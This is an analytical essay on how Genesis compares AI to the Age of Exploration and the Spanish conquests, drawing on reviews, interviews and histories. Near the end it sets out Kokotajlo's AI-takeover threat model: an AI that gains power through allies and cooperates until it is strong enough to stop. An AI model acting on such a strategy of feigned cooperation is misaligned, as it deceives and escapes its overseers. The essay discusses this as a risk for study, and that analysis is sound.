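# The Age of Exploration as a comparison for AI in Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie's Genesis

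## The book, its authors and the comparison it makes

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024) is a book about what artificial intelligence may do to human knowledge, politics and security. Its authors are the American statesman Henry Kissinger, who died before it appeared, and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. The first chapter, "Discovery", begins with people who travelled to places their maps did not cover, then treats AI as a new explorer in the same tradition.

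The comparison draws on the Age of Exploration, which historians also call the Age of Discovery. From the early 1400s to the 1600s, European states sent ships to seas and lands unknown to them, though people already lived in most of those lands. Columbus crossed the Atlantic during this period, in 1492. Ferdinand Magellan led an expedition out of Spain in 1519, and its few survivors were the first people to sail around the world.

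Before *Genesis* turned to the Age of Exploration, Kissinger's main historical example in his writing on AI was the Enlightenment, the movement of the 1600s and 1700s that replaced religious authority with reason.

### The authors and the making of the book

Kissinger (1923–2023) grew up in Germany, taught at Harvard for two decades, then served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. He made his name in 1957 with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, in which he argued that a nuclear power needed options short of all-out war. Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and led it as chief executive and later as chairman. Mundie worked at Microsoft from 1992 to 2014 and left as its chief research and strategy officer. These career details are from the publisher's announcement, Little, Brown's *GENESIS* (2024), which presents the book as the sequel to *The Age of AI*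 (2021), which Kissinger and Schmidt wrote with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

Kissinger became interested in AI by accident. In a public conversation, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled trying to avoid a lecture on AI at a conference. Schmidt, whom he barely knew, was standing in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of the board game Go. Kissinger's account implies that the lecture took place in 2015, but Smith's review of an advance copy of the book, also titled *Genesis*, places it at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private annual conference of politicians and business leaders.

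Informal discussion groups followed. In *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, the lawyer Ralph Losey retells Schmidt's story of how Kissinger was then introduced to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Invited to try one of Amodei's models, Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. By Schmidt's account, the model's detailed plan first made Kissinger grasp the power of the technology. He never claimed to understand the engineering. Smith quotes him as saying, "You people work on the applications. I work on the implications."

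It is harder to establish who wrote what. According to Losey, Schmidt says that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before his death on 29 November 2023. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Schmidt and Mundie finished the work after Kissinger died, at his request. Both accounts can be true if the last chapter existed in draft but the manuscript as a whole still needed work. The book went on sale on 19 November 2024. The title page names Eleanor Runde below the three authors, after the word "with", and Smith lists her as the editor.

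The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword, which also appears in the Czech edition (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, *Genesis*, 2025). He attributes the book's optimism to Schmidt and Mundie and its recurring warnings to Kissinger. His view carries some weight because he knows Kissinger's voice well, but it isn't a record of who wrote what. It also does little to show who shaped "Discovery", which combines a historian's material with what looks, at least in summary, like Schmidt and Mundie's optimism.

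### Where the explorers stand in the book

The main text is 218 pages long and has three parts. Part I, "In the Beginning", contains the chapters "Discovery", "The Brain" and "Reality". Part II, "The Four Branches", contains "Politics", "Security", "Prosperity" and "Science". Part III, "The Tree of Life", has one chapter, "Strategy". A short conclusion follows.

"Discovery" starts on page 9, directly after the introduction, and fills 28 pages. The chapter on science, where a reader might expect a discussion of discovery, comes about 150 pages later and is shorter. So the book introduces the explorers before discussing what AI might do to governments, armies or wages, rather than using them just to illustrate an argument about science.

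Two summaries say the first chapter opens with explorers. survival8's blog post *Discovery (Chapter 1)* (2026) starts with voyages, particularly Magellan's. SoBrief's *Genesis*, on a site that condenses books, pairs Magellan with Ernest Shackleton, who turned back 97 miles short of the South Pole because his team could not have made the return journey safely. The first lesson it draws from the book is to treat AI as a new explorer. Bayesian Investor, who has less patience for this device, also describes an opening of "historical vignettes" before the discussion of AI in *Book review* (2024). In *Genius Across The Ages* (2024), Frank Diana picks out a related theme, the polymath, or person who has mastered several fields of knowledge. He reports that the book presents polymaths as people who have driven human progress.

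Shackleton's march took place in 1909, some three centuries after the Age of Exploration began to wind down. *Genesis* therefore includes a wider group of explorers than the period's name suggests. Those who sailed in the 1400s and 1500s are the earliest and best known of them.

This report draws directly on the book's contents page and Ferguson's foreword, and on passages that Losey reproduces, with page numbers, from the conclusion and the chapters on security, prosperity and strategy. The account of "Discovery" relies on summaries and reviews, which are fairly reliable for the chapter's examples and general argument but not for its exact wording or any qualifications it includes. The account of a later chapter, which begins with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, comes mainly from an interview Schmidt gave.

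### What the authors argue overall

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie believe that AI could produce a new baseline of wealth and well-being, and that people freed from paid labour might go on working "for pleasure and pride", as Losey quotes them. Ferguson writes in the foreword that they also expect AI could ease the burdens of work and class and narrow differences in living standards between nations and between families. At the launch, Axios (2024) highlighted the phrase "polymath in your pocket", which describes the benefit they see for ordinary people, who might use such a system to diagnose an illness.

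Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie also warn that human survival is at stake. They expect a security dilemma, in which each state's effort to protect itself makes the others less safe, to worsen as the first superintelligence approaches. Ferguson lists six outcomes they sketch and finds none attractive. In one, humanity loses control while many rivals compete; in another, the companies that own AI come close to total domination; in a third, AI matters most as an object of religion. Another concern throughout the book is that people may drift back to a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly, if they cannot follow how AI reaches its conclusions.

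Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie reduce their strategy to one question: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" They reject redesigning the human body and mind to keep pace with machines, and prefer to make the machines more human, which requires some agreement on what human dignity is. They also hold that only AI can manage some of the risks of AI, especially in diplomacy and defence. This is in tension with their statement, quoted in The Washington Times, that people cannot rely solely on machines to tame themselves. The word "solely" makes the two claims compatible, but they are still asking a lot of a technology they do not trust. They end by calling their attitude "sober optimism". Mitchell Reiss, reviewing the book for The Spectator, noted that they give humanity a decade at most to get things right.

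### From the Enlightenment to the voyages

Kissinger made his first comparison in June 2018, in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay for The Atlantic. He called the printing press the invention that had most altered modern history until then. Printing let the search for empirical knowledge displace church doctrine, and an Age of Reason slowly replaced an Age of Religion. He thought AI was reversing the order of events. The Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread, but now the technology had come first, with no philosophy to guide it. He worried that AI would misinterpret its instructions, that it would change how people think even when it worked, and above all that it would reach correct answers it could not explain. The essay also has one sentence on the Incas and the Spanish, which anticipates a later, darker comparison with the same centuries.

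Kissinger kept to this comparison for years. In 2019 he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis* that absorbing AI into an existing culture had no precedent, though the passage from the medieval to the modern world came closest. *The Age of AI* followed in 2021. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that its main point was that the world was moving into "something of the same impact as the Enlightenment". The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) took the same message from it, that AI would challenge the primacy human reason had held since the Enlightenment. When ChatGPT appeared, the three returned to the comparison with the printing press in an essay that Berkowitz (2023) discusses in *The New Human-Machine World*.

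One example they gave in 2021 of explorers replacing philosophers was the search for a new antibiotic. Researchers at MIT wanted one unlike those that bacteria already resist. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that the researchers built one neural network to propose candidates from about 100 million compounds and a second to grade each candidate by how much it differed from existing drugs. The result, halicin, appeared to work well. Kissinger interrupted to say that the scientists knew that it worked but not why.

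Halicin is a problem in the comparison with the Enlightenment because it is a result without a reason, and giving reasons was the whole point of the Enlightenment. In the comparison with the voyages, it looks more like a discovery of land. Magellan's surviving crew did not need to explain why there was a strait at the foot of South America; it was enough that they had found it and that other ships could follow. The newer comparison also changes the machine's role from a tool like the printing press, which people use to spread what they have already thought, to an explorer that goes somewhere and brings back news. It therefore makes AI's opacity easier to accept and treats AI as much more independent.

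### What an analogy can and cannot do

An analogy has a *source*, the familiar case that someone reasons from, and a *target*, the case they are trying to understand. The *mapping* pairs parts of the source with the parts of the target they stand for. In the early 1900s, for example, physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. The solar system was the source, the atom was the target, and the mapping paired the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons.

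That picture led physicists to ask good questions, such as what keeps the electrons in place. It also failed in a way that nobody could have discovered by studying planets. A planet can circle the sun for billions of years, but according to the physics of the time, an electrically charged particle on such a path would radiate its energy away and spiral into the nucleus almost at once. Since atoms are stable, electrons must be doing something else, and physicists had to study the atom itself to learn what.

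The opening chapter of *Genesis* compares AI to the voyages of exploration, pairing the AI system with the explorer and undiscovered knowledge with unknown territory. This explorer comparison raises questions that people tend to miss when they call AI a "tool", such as who pays for the voyage, who owns what it finds, and whether anyone at home can check the chart. It also evokes the courage and wonder associated with sea voyages, along with an acceptance that some ships will not return. But it cannot prove a forecast. The return of 18 of Magellan's men is not evidence about what an AI system will discover or what will be lost in the process.

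Kissinger knew that historical comparisons have limits. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which compares AI with nuclear weapons, he and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that "History is not a cookbook". They held that the two technologies differed at least as much as they resembled each other, but still thought the nuclear record was the best guidance available to leaders.

Ferguson's foreword shows how much the choice of comparison can shape expectations. He too reasons from nuclear fission, which German chemists discovered in 1938. The first bomb took a little over five years to build after that, while the first nuclear power station did not start operating until 1951. The world now has roughly 12,500 warheads and 436 reactors. A reader who comes to AI from those figures will be thinking about weapons when "Discovery" opens with ships a few pages later.

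Comparisons to the same period can have opposite moods. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on Schmidt's NPR interview about the book. A later chapter of the book starts with the Spanish arrival in Mexico and asks whether AI might conquer humanity. In that comparison, the Spaniards stand for AI and the Aztecs for humanity. The Spaniards reached Mexico in 1519, the same year Magellan set sail.

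## How the book presents AI as an explorer

"Discovery" traces exploration from sailors to polymaths to AI. People used to explore by going to dangerous places, and many of them died there. Once they had mapped most of the Earth, they turned to exploring ideas, and polymaths took over from sailors. But polymaths get tired and eventually die, which limits how much any one of them can learn. AI does not have those limits, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect it to go further than human explorers have.

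survival8 sets out these steps most fully. However, the blog gets the book's subtitle wrong and leaves Mundie off the list of authors, so its details need support from elsewhere. Schmidt and Mundie's interviews support the part about polymaths well. The historical examples have less behind them.

### What the voyages cost

Magellan left Spain in September 1519 with five ships. Antonio Pigafetta, an Italian volunteer who wrote the longest account of the expedition, counted 237 men aboard, but Skelton (2025) corrects this to between 270 and 280 in *Magellan's Voyage*. One ship, the *Victoria*, returned in September 1522 with 18 European survivors, about 7% of those who had set out.

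The 7% figure is the share of the men who finished the voyage on the *Victoria*. The share who lived was higher, though both survival8 and SoBrief give the impression that nobody else got back. The pilot of another ship, the *Santo Antonio*, deserted in the strait at the foot of South America, put his captain in irons and reached Seville in May 1521. It was still a terrible journey. The ships that went on spent three months and twenty days in the Pacific without fresh provisions. Pigafetta describes men eating wormy biscuit dust and ox-hide softened in seawater, and a rat cost nearly a week's pay.

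SoBrief compares this expedition with two others. Shackleton's retreat shows that exploration requires judgement as well as courage. Zheng He, the Chinese admiral who led huge fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early 1400s, shows that it also requires a sponsor. His fleets depended on state money, and the voyages ended when the state's political priorities changed. survival8 mentions neither man, but it does mention Antarctica, Vasco da Gama and the moon landings.

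### From sailors to polymaths

survival8 names three of the book's polymaths. Ibn al-Haytham was a medieval scholar best known for his work on optics, Leonardo da Vinci was a painter who also studied anatomy and engineering, and John von Neumann was a mathematician who helped to found both game theory and modern computing. They explored the structure of reality in the way that Magellan explored the oceans.

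People explored the sea and the sciences at the same time, and each helped the other, so the claim that one frontier closed and another opened doesn't work very well as chronology. Ibn al-Haytham died more than 400 years before Columbus sailed, and Leonardo died in 1519, the year Magellan left Spain. The claim is better read as a way of arranging the examples so that AI comes next.

Even polymaths are limited, because a lifetime is barely long enough to master one subject and people need rest. AI can work without a break. According to SoBrief, it can also test possibilities without fear or shame, while its developers quickly repeat failed attempts.

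Mundie made the same argument in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), saying that AI systems would master a wider range of subjects than any person or team ever could, and that people would not understand everything the systems did. Schmidt uses a more everyday image, the "polymath in your pocket." *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reports that he told ABC News everyone would have an Einstein and a Leonardo to advise them.

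Schmidt's polymath is an adviser that answers questions, whereas Mundie expects AI to be more independent. In an interview with Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, Mundie called AI the first human invention that "doesn't stop at being a tool", because it will come to make its own decisions and act on them. Only Mundie's description fits an explorer, since Schmidt's adviser could help people enormously without discovering anything new.

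Kissinger's admiration for polymaths also had a practical side. According to Losey, Schmidt says Kissinger thought technologists knew too little about history and politics, and told Schmidt that he "should not be in charge of anything". Schmidt agreed that other people should help make the decisions.

### Islands joined under the sea

The chapter's case for AI rests on breadth as well as stamina. survival8 describes an image of human knowledge as a group of islands. Each island is a field, such as physics or medicine, and its peak is what people in that field understand best. Below the waterline, the islands are one landmass. Specialists mostly stay on their own island, but AI could survey the whole seabed and find connections that nobody had suspected.

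SoBrief includes the claim that AI may link fields and reach knowledge human minds cannot reach alone, but not the image of islands, so the claim is better sourced than the image. The claim is also plausible, because some of the great advances in science joined separate subjects. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found that light was an electromagnetic wave, which connected optics with the study of electricity and magnetism. But the image assumes that the hidden connections exist and that AI can tell them from the many coincidences it would find by comparing every field with every other.

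*Genesis* seems to claim that AI will be good at choosing where to explore. According to a passage Smith quotes, AI "can judge with exceptional accuracy the most promising avenues for further exploration", and can then test and reverse millions of choices. Smith gives no page number and quotes several of Kissinger's works in the same review, so the passage is probably, but not certainly, from *Genesis*. If it is, the book credits AI with an explorer's judgement about where to go, which is much more than tireless labour.

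survival8 describes three ages of discovery. In the first, people mapped the Earth, and in the second they worked out the laws of nature. The third will be computational. Humanity has produced only a few people like Magellan or Einstein, but AI could run thousands of explorations at once. survival8 adds that computing power may come to measure a nation's strength, as territory once did.

One of the book's examples, the search for extraterrestrial life, comes close to exploration in the old sense. In a passage readers posted on Goodreads' *Genesis Quotes* page, AI sifts through billions of possible signs of alien technology and separates human interference from signals that might have another origin. SoBrief mentions the same example next to its account of the voyages.

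### AlphaGo as the first example

In 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. According to survival8, the program learned from millions of earlier moves and then made some that no human had played. Genesis takes this as a sign that AI can add to human knowledge as well as repeat it. SoBrief adds that players struggled to judge the reasoning behind an unexpected move.

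AlphaGo is good evidence that a machine can find something new in a field people have studied for centuries, but poor evidence for the rest of the chapter. It could only play Go, so it was not a polymath. Go also has fixed rules and every game ends with a result, so AlphaGo could easily find out which moves worked. Magellan could not check his decisions so easily, and neither can a doctor looking for the cause of a disease.

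A better example is AlphaFold, which appears in the book's later discussion of science. This system, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and its database holds more than 200 million structures, according to SoBrief. Ferguson considers it a much more important breakthrough than ChatGPT. AlphaFold's database is like a chart of a long coastline drawn before any ship has been there. Biologists can use the predictions at once, but they still have to check the parts on which a treatment depends.

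### What AI brought back in 2026

The day after *Genesis* came out, Schmidt told students that AI would transform "Chemistry, science, math" (Princeton University, 2024). The explorer comparison is now easiest to test in mathematics, because mathematicians can be certain whether a result is right.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how he found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Where it isn't zero, neighbouring inputs give different outputs, so the map can be reversed near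 that point. As Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the whole map.

Fable's map uses three variables. Its determinant is constant and nonzero, yet some different inputs give the same output, so the output does not always determine the input. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms this with software that checks every step of a proof. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* checks it with a few lines of code. Tao noted that the map is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

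This is a very strong case for the explorer comparison because the counterexample, like the strait that Magellan found, was hard to discover but is easy for others to reach once they know where it is.

The counterexample is also a good test of the common objection that an explorer can report what he saw, while an AI system produces results nobody understands. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that AI gave no explanation for the counterexample, and they try to supply one. They can explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but why those combinations have their particular coefficients remains an open problem. As with halicin, people know that the result works but only partly understand why.

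A second result makes the objection look too sweeping. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This famous 1859 conjecture says that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Claude did not prove it, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of those points that lie on the line. Anthropic published Claude's paper, a version for computer checking, transcripts, and the model's own explanation of how it reached the result.

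A model's explanation of its result may not describe what happened inside the model, but explorers' reports were not very reliable either. Pigafetta miscounted the crew, took an electrical glow on the mast for a saint, and wrote that the tallest sailors came up only to the waist of a man in Patagonia. Later scholars corrected him from other records. The main difference is how much the reader can check. A mathematical proof is easier to check than a traveller's tale, while an opaque medical prediction may be harder to check than either. This objection to the comparison is therefore weak in mathematics and much stronger in medicine.

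Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis also fits the comparison because it led to something other than what Claude set out to find. Skelton explains that Magellan expected only to reach the Spice Islands by going west, although survival8 says he set out to sail around the world. In Skelton's view, the gap between what Magellan expected and what he found enriched human knowledge. Lifespan seems to have mattered too. Scientific American reported that most serious mathematicians avoided the problem as a waste of their precious time, and described Claude as "free of mortality".

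But people still had a large part in these discoveries. Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question about the Jacobian conjecture. An Anthropic employee chose the Riemann hypothesis, and the company says that Claude was sceptical of its own finding until it received encouraging prompts. In March 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In these three cases people chose the problems that AI worked on, which makes AI more like a brilliant ship's pilot than like Magellan, who planned his own expedition. LSE lists humanity's future role in discovery among the questions that *Genesis* tries to answer.

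The three results also give little support to the image of the islands. All of them are about mathematics, and the claim that AI will connect distant fields needs evidence from more than one field.

### Who takes the risk and who can turn back

Magellan died on his voyage, and Shackleton would have died with his men if he had pressed on and run out of food. An AI system faces no such risk. SoBrief, commenting on the book, notes that AI can remove some of the bodily danger from exploration, but communities, institutions or ecosystems may still bear the consequences. This matters a great deal if the experiment is a new drug or an attempt to alter the climate, but hardly at all if a model fails to prove a theorem, which wastes only time and money.

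Shackleton turned back because he feared for his men's lives. SoBrief's account presents AI's lack of fear as an advantage, because it lets a system keep trying. But if AI lacks Shackleton's reason for stopping, someone else has to decide when it should stop.

Confino reports Schmidt's view that a person should keep a "hand on the plug" and that people should seriously consider unplugging a system once it can improve itself. Schmidt also said that Kissinger felt strongly that technologists should not make such decisions alone. The book takes a similar line. Losey quotes its wish that humans keep "the power of conscious choice" and its question about how people can speed up only the desirable paths for AI and delay the others. These comments leave open who would decide to unplug a system.

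Mundie's interviewer at Marketplace raised a claim from near the end of the book, that having no artificial general intelligence would be better than having even one that is not aligned with humans. This sounds like Shackleton's reasoning. She asked why, given that claim, he and his co-authors did not want to shut the technology down. Mundie replied that it was "a lost cause" unless every actor on the planet stopped. The book's conclusion, in a passage Ferguson quotes in the foreword, gives a reason to doubt that they all would. It predicts that the fearful will slow their own work and sabotage other people's, while the confident will hide what they can do and secretly speed up.

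Mundie's own proposal shows that his reply is too absolute. He wants governments to cooperate as they did on nuclear weapons, and to use economic pressure to slow those who refuse to take part. That would be worth doing even if it didn't stop everyone.

Still, he has identified the weakest part of the comparison with Shackleton, whose decision settled the matter for everyone with him on the ice. Zheng He's fleets are closer to the situation with AI, because China could end its own voyages but not prevent Portuguese ships from reaching the Indian Ocean later that century. The *Santo Antonio* is closer still. Its crew decided they had gone far enough and went home to Spain, where the authorities took their side, but the three ships they had left in the strait sailed on into the Pacific.

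## Conquest and colonisation: what the exploration story omits and where it returns

In March 1518 King Charles I of Spain contracted Magellan and his partner, the astronomer Rui Faleiro, to reach the Spice Islands, in what is now Indonesia, by sailing west. Spain and Portugal had agreed in 1494 to split the lands outside Europe along a line through the Atlantic, and Charles hoped that the islands, on the other side of the globe, would fall in Spain's half. The contract promised the partners a ten-year monopoly on the route and a twentieth of the profits from any lands they found. They would also govern those lands for Spain and could pass the office to their heirs.

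People already lived in most of the places where the fleet stopped. Pigafetta describes how Magellan tricked two Patagonian men into leg irons so that he could take them to Charles. Both died at sea. After islanders at Guam took one of the ships' boats, Magellan landed with forty armed men, burned forty or fifty houses and killed seven people.

In April 1521 Magellan reached Cebu, in the Philippines, where the local ruler, Humabon, accepted baptism and an alliance with Spain. Magellan then ordered the neighbouring chiefs to obey Humabon. Lapulapu, a chief on the nearby island of Mactan, refused. On 27 April Magellan waded ashore on Mactan with about fifty men to face a force that Pigafetta put at 1,500. The defenders aimed at the Spaniards' unarmoured legs and killed Magellan in the shallows. Storms and hunger killed many of his crew, but he died trying to impose Spanish authority on Mactan.

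None of this appears in the summaries of "Discovery". survival8 lists starvation, shipwreck and political conflict among the risks adventurers faced, and mentions only that Magellan did not come back. SoBrief gives the crew's losses and, in its own commentary, raises the question of whose interests a voyage serves. Neither mentions the inhabitants. The claim that the chapter leaves out conquest is therefore an inference from two summaries, and a summary of 28 pages can easily drop a paragraph. But if the chapter discusses Mactan, neither summariser thought it mattered to the argument.

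### How many people died

The consequences of European arrival were far greater in the Americas. A widely repeated figure, 56 million deaths by 1600, comes from *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether so many deaths could have changed the climate.

Nobody counted the population of the Americas before 1492. The Spaniards reached Mexico in 1519 but took no comprehensive census there until 1568, after repeated epidemics. Researchers work backwards from the sizes of armies, tribute lists, baptism records and house remains, and each method needs assumptions, such as how many people lived in a house. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, repeatedly drew from the estimates for each region, and added up the regions. Their central estimate for the Americas is 60.5 million, and the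 middle half of their results runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. They estimate that the population fell by about 90% within a century, to 6.1 million in 1600.

Subtracting one central estimate from the other gives a little over 54 million deaths. The figure of 56 million is in the paper's list of highlights, which New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019) reprints. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting population. Estimates for Mexico alone run from under 3 million to over 52 million. Scholars using the same report by the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas have estimated the population of the Caribbean island of Hispaniola at anywhere from 60,000 to 8 million. Pooling such estimates shows how far experts disagree but can't correct an error that many of them share.

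Koch and colleagues also list two earlier reconstructions that start from about 41 million people and imply roughly 27 million and 32 million deaths by 1600. So the true number could be much lower than 56 million, though even the lower of these two estimates means that about two thirds of the population died.

Climate records offer a partial check on population estimates. Ice cores from Antarctica show that carbon dioxide in the air fell by 7 to 10 parts per million in the late 1500s and early 1600s. Koch and colleagues calculate that vegetation grew back on about 56 million hectares of abandoned land, and that changes in land use, mostly in the Americas, account for 47% to 67% of the fall. Regrowth on that scale would be hard to explain if few people had farmed the land before 1492. Earlier modelling studies reached different conclusions about whether the effect was large enough to detect,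 so this evidence supports a high population estimate but doesn't settle the question.

Koch and colleagues attribute the deaths to epidemics. Pruitt (2019), reporting on their work for History.com, adds warfare, slavery and other brutality. Las Casas had described the brutality in 1542, in a book that Winter's *Conquest* uses as a starting point. It covers massacres by Velázquez in Cuba, Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru. The causes are hard to separate because people who are hungry, displaced or forced to work in mines are more likely to die of an infection.

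Epidemics also often spread ahead of the explorers, into places no European had yet seen. This complicates the comparison of AI with an explorer, because even a peaceful crew could have carried smallpox ashore. The stories of Magellan and Shackleton focus on the danger to the expedition's members, but in the Americas by far the greatest danger was to people who had no say in whether the ships came.

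### The Aztec story in "Politics"

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie do discuss conquest. Michigan Public describes a chapter that opens with the Spanish invasion of Mexico, which is almost certainly the fourth, "Politics". survival8's *Politics (Ch.4)* (2026) begins with the same story and moves on to Plato's philosopher-king, a perfectly wise ruler, whom Schmidt also discussed in his NPR interview. In the contents list of *Genesis*, "Politics" starts on page 81 and takes up 28 pages, as many as "Discovery".

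As survival8 tells it, the Aztecs saw strangers who rode animals like giant deer and carried weapons that sounded like thunder. Some Aztecs thought the newcomers might be divine messengers, while others suspected danger. The emperor, Montezuma, hesitated. Hernán Cortés, the Spanish commander, then took him captive and ruled the empire through him. Michigan Public adds that Montezuma met the Spaniards and took their advice before he became their hostage, a step that matters for the comparison with AI.

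This conquest comparison is therefore about dependence rather than massacre. A ruler lets a capable stranger advise him, comes to depend on the stranger, and ends up holding an office whose decisions someone else makes. The rest of the chapter seems to follow from this. According to survival8, it discusses AI as an adviser to elected leaders and whether a government should follow a recommendation that would benefit humanity in the long run but harm people alive today. Schmidt told NPR that if someone wrote "the perfect computer to tell people what to do", people would revolt, and that he preferred democracy.

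Kissinger had already wondered in a 2018 Atlantic essay, excerpted in History News Network's *Henry Kissinger is worried about AI?*, whether human history might "go the way of the Incas", who had faced a Spanish culture they found incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring. He was worried about machines that pursue ends people have no way to understand. Bayesian Investor takes a simpler point from the later Aztec version of the comparison, that humanity is about as well prepared for AI as the Aztecs were for the Spaniards.

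Incomprehension helps to explain the Incas' first disaster, when Francisco Pizarro seized their emperor, Atahualpa, in 1532. But they soon came to understand the Spaniards fairly well. By 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, was leading a huge revolt, and some of his fighters used captured horses and swords. The Incas still lost, although an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

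### Did the Aztecs take the Spaniards for gods?

Many historians now reject the best-known story about the conquest of Mexico, that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god. In "Burying the White Gods" (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend argues that this story took shape after the conquest. Cortés did not make the claim in his letters. The most famous indigenous account that supports it is the Florentine Codex, which Nahua scholars compiled with a Franciscan friar decades later, when they had reason to look for omens that would explain their people's defeat.

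Townsend suggests that the story has lasted because it answers the frightening question of how a few hundred Spaniards could defeat a great state. If the Aztecs were simply too devout, the disaster was "no one's fault". She attributes the defeat to technology instead. The Spaniards had steel, horses and ships that could bring more of both. Montezuma collected careful reports about them and understood that he was at a disadvantage.

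Mexico News Daily's *Did the Mexica consider Hernán Cortés a god?* is about Anna Della Subin's book on men mistaken for gods. Subin also doubts the story, and places it in a long series of similar tales from Mexico in the 1500s to Ethiopia in the 1900s.

Matthew Restall goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). The New York Review of Books describes his subject as the way Cortés simplified events in his letters. Restall argues that Cortés invented Montezuma's surrender, and doubts that Cortés held the emperor captive for most of the months when he claimed to rule through him. Cortés had a motive to invent the surrender, because if Montezuma had submitted to the Spanish king, Aztecs who later fought back were rebels and Cortés could present his war as lawful. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, finds the same pattern across the Spanish sources, which present an exploitative project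 as a just war.

Restall's argument weakens "Politics" more than Townsend's does. In survival8's version, only some of the Aztecs believe the visitors are divine, and SoBrief calls the meeting of Cortés and Montezuma "contested", so the book may well treat that belief carefully. But its warning about a ruler who becomes a figurehead relies on Montezuma's captivity, and much of the evidence for that captivity comes from Cortés, who benefited from the story.

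Townsend's account makes the conquest comparison more worrying. If the Aztecs lost because they were in awe of the newcomers, people today could protect themselves by not being in awe of AI. But if Montezuma saw the situation clearly and had no good options, understanding the danger isn't enough, and the Aztecs needed to act before the Spanish ships arrived.

### Allies and disease

Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never subdued, and from other cities, rather than with a few hundred Spaniards alone. Gardiner treats such defections as central to the empire's fall. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to join him, since they wanted to be rid of a dangerous neighbour and the Spaniards looked like useful allies.

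When Humabon offered to join the fight at Mactan, Magellan told him to stay in his boats and watch how Spaniards fought. Cortés, who took the Aztec capital less than four months after Magellan's death, let his allies do most of the fighting.

Some people in Mexico allied with the Spaniards because they saw an opportunity, so the conquest was not a contest between the Spaniards and a united population. The equivalent danger with AI is that a government or company gives power to a system in order to beat a rival, and finds out too late that it has strengthened a third party. The security dilemma that *Genesis* describes elsewhere would push states to take that risk.

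Disease also changes the comparison. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Montezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, before the final siege. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. The more disease contributed to the Spanish victory, the less the conquest proves about what a small, clever group can do. AI has no obvious counterpart to an infection that the conquerors carry without understanding it, though the nearest would be serious unintended harm.

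The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defends the precedent in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk. It summarises his earlier writing on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period. Kokotajlo disputes the assumption that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. The conquistadors started with very little and gained strength by turning local people into soldiers. By his reckoning, 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, so he counts the alliances as part of how a takeover works. He also thinks the conquistadors' treachery is a precedent for an AI system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

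He uses Afonso de Albuquerque to answer the objection that disease explains European conquests. In Asia, the Portuguese had no epidemic to help them and usually only about a thousand European soldiers, yet they took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. But they controlled ports and sea lanes, not the large states inland, and Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. His case shows that a small force can seize chokepoints, but not that it can conquer a continent.

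Kokotajlo also chose only successful takeovers as his three examples. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Magellan had guns, armour and a willing ally, and lost to a local chief. Kokotajlo needs only to show that such takeovers can happen, so these failures don't refute him, but they do mean that his examples can't show how likely a takeover is. He said in the talk that he had since read more history without changing his overall opinion.

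### A third comparison, with companies as the empire

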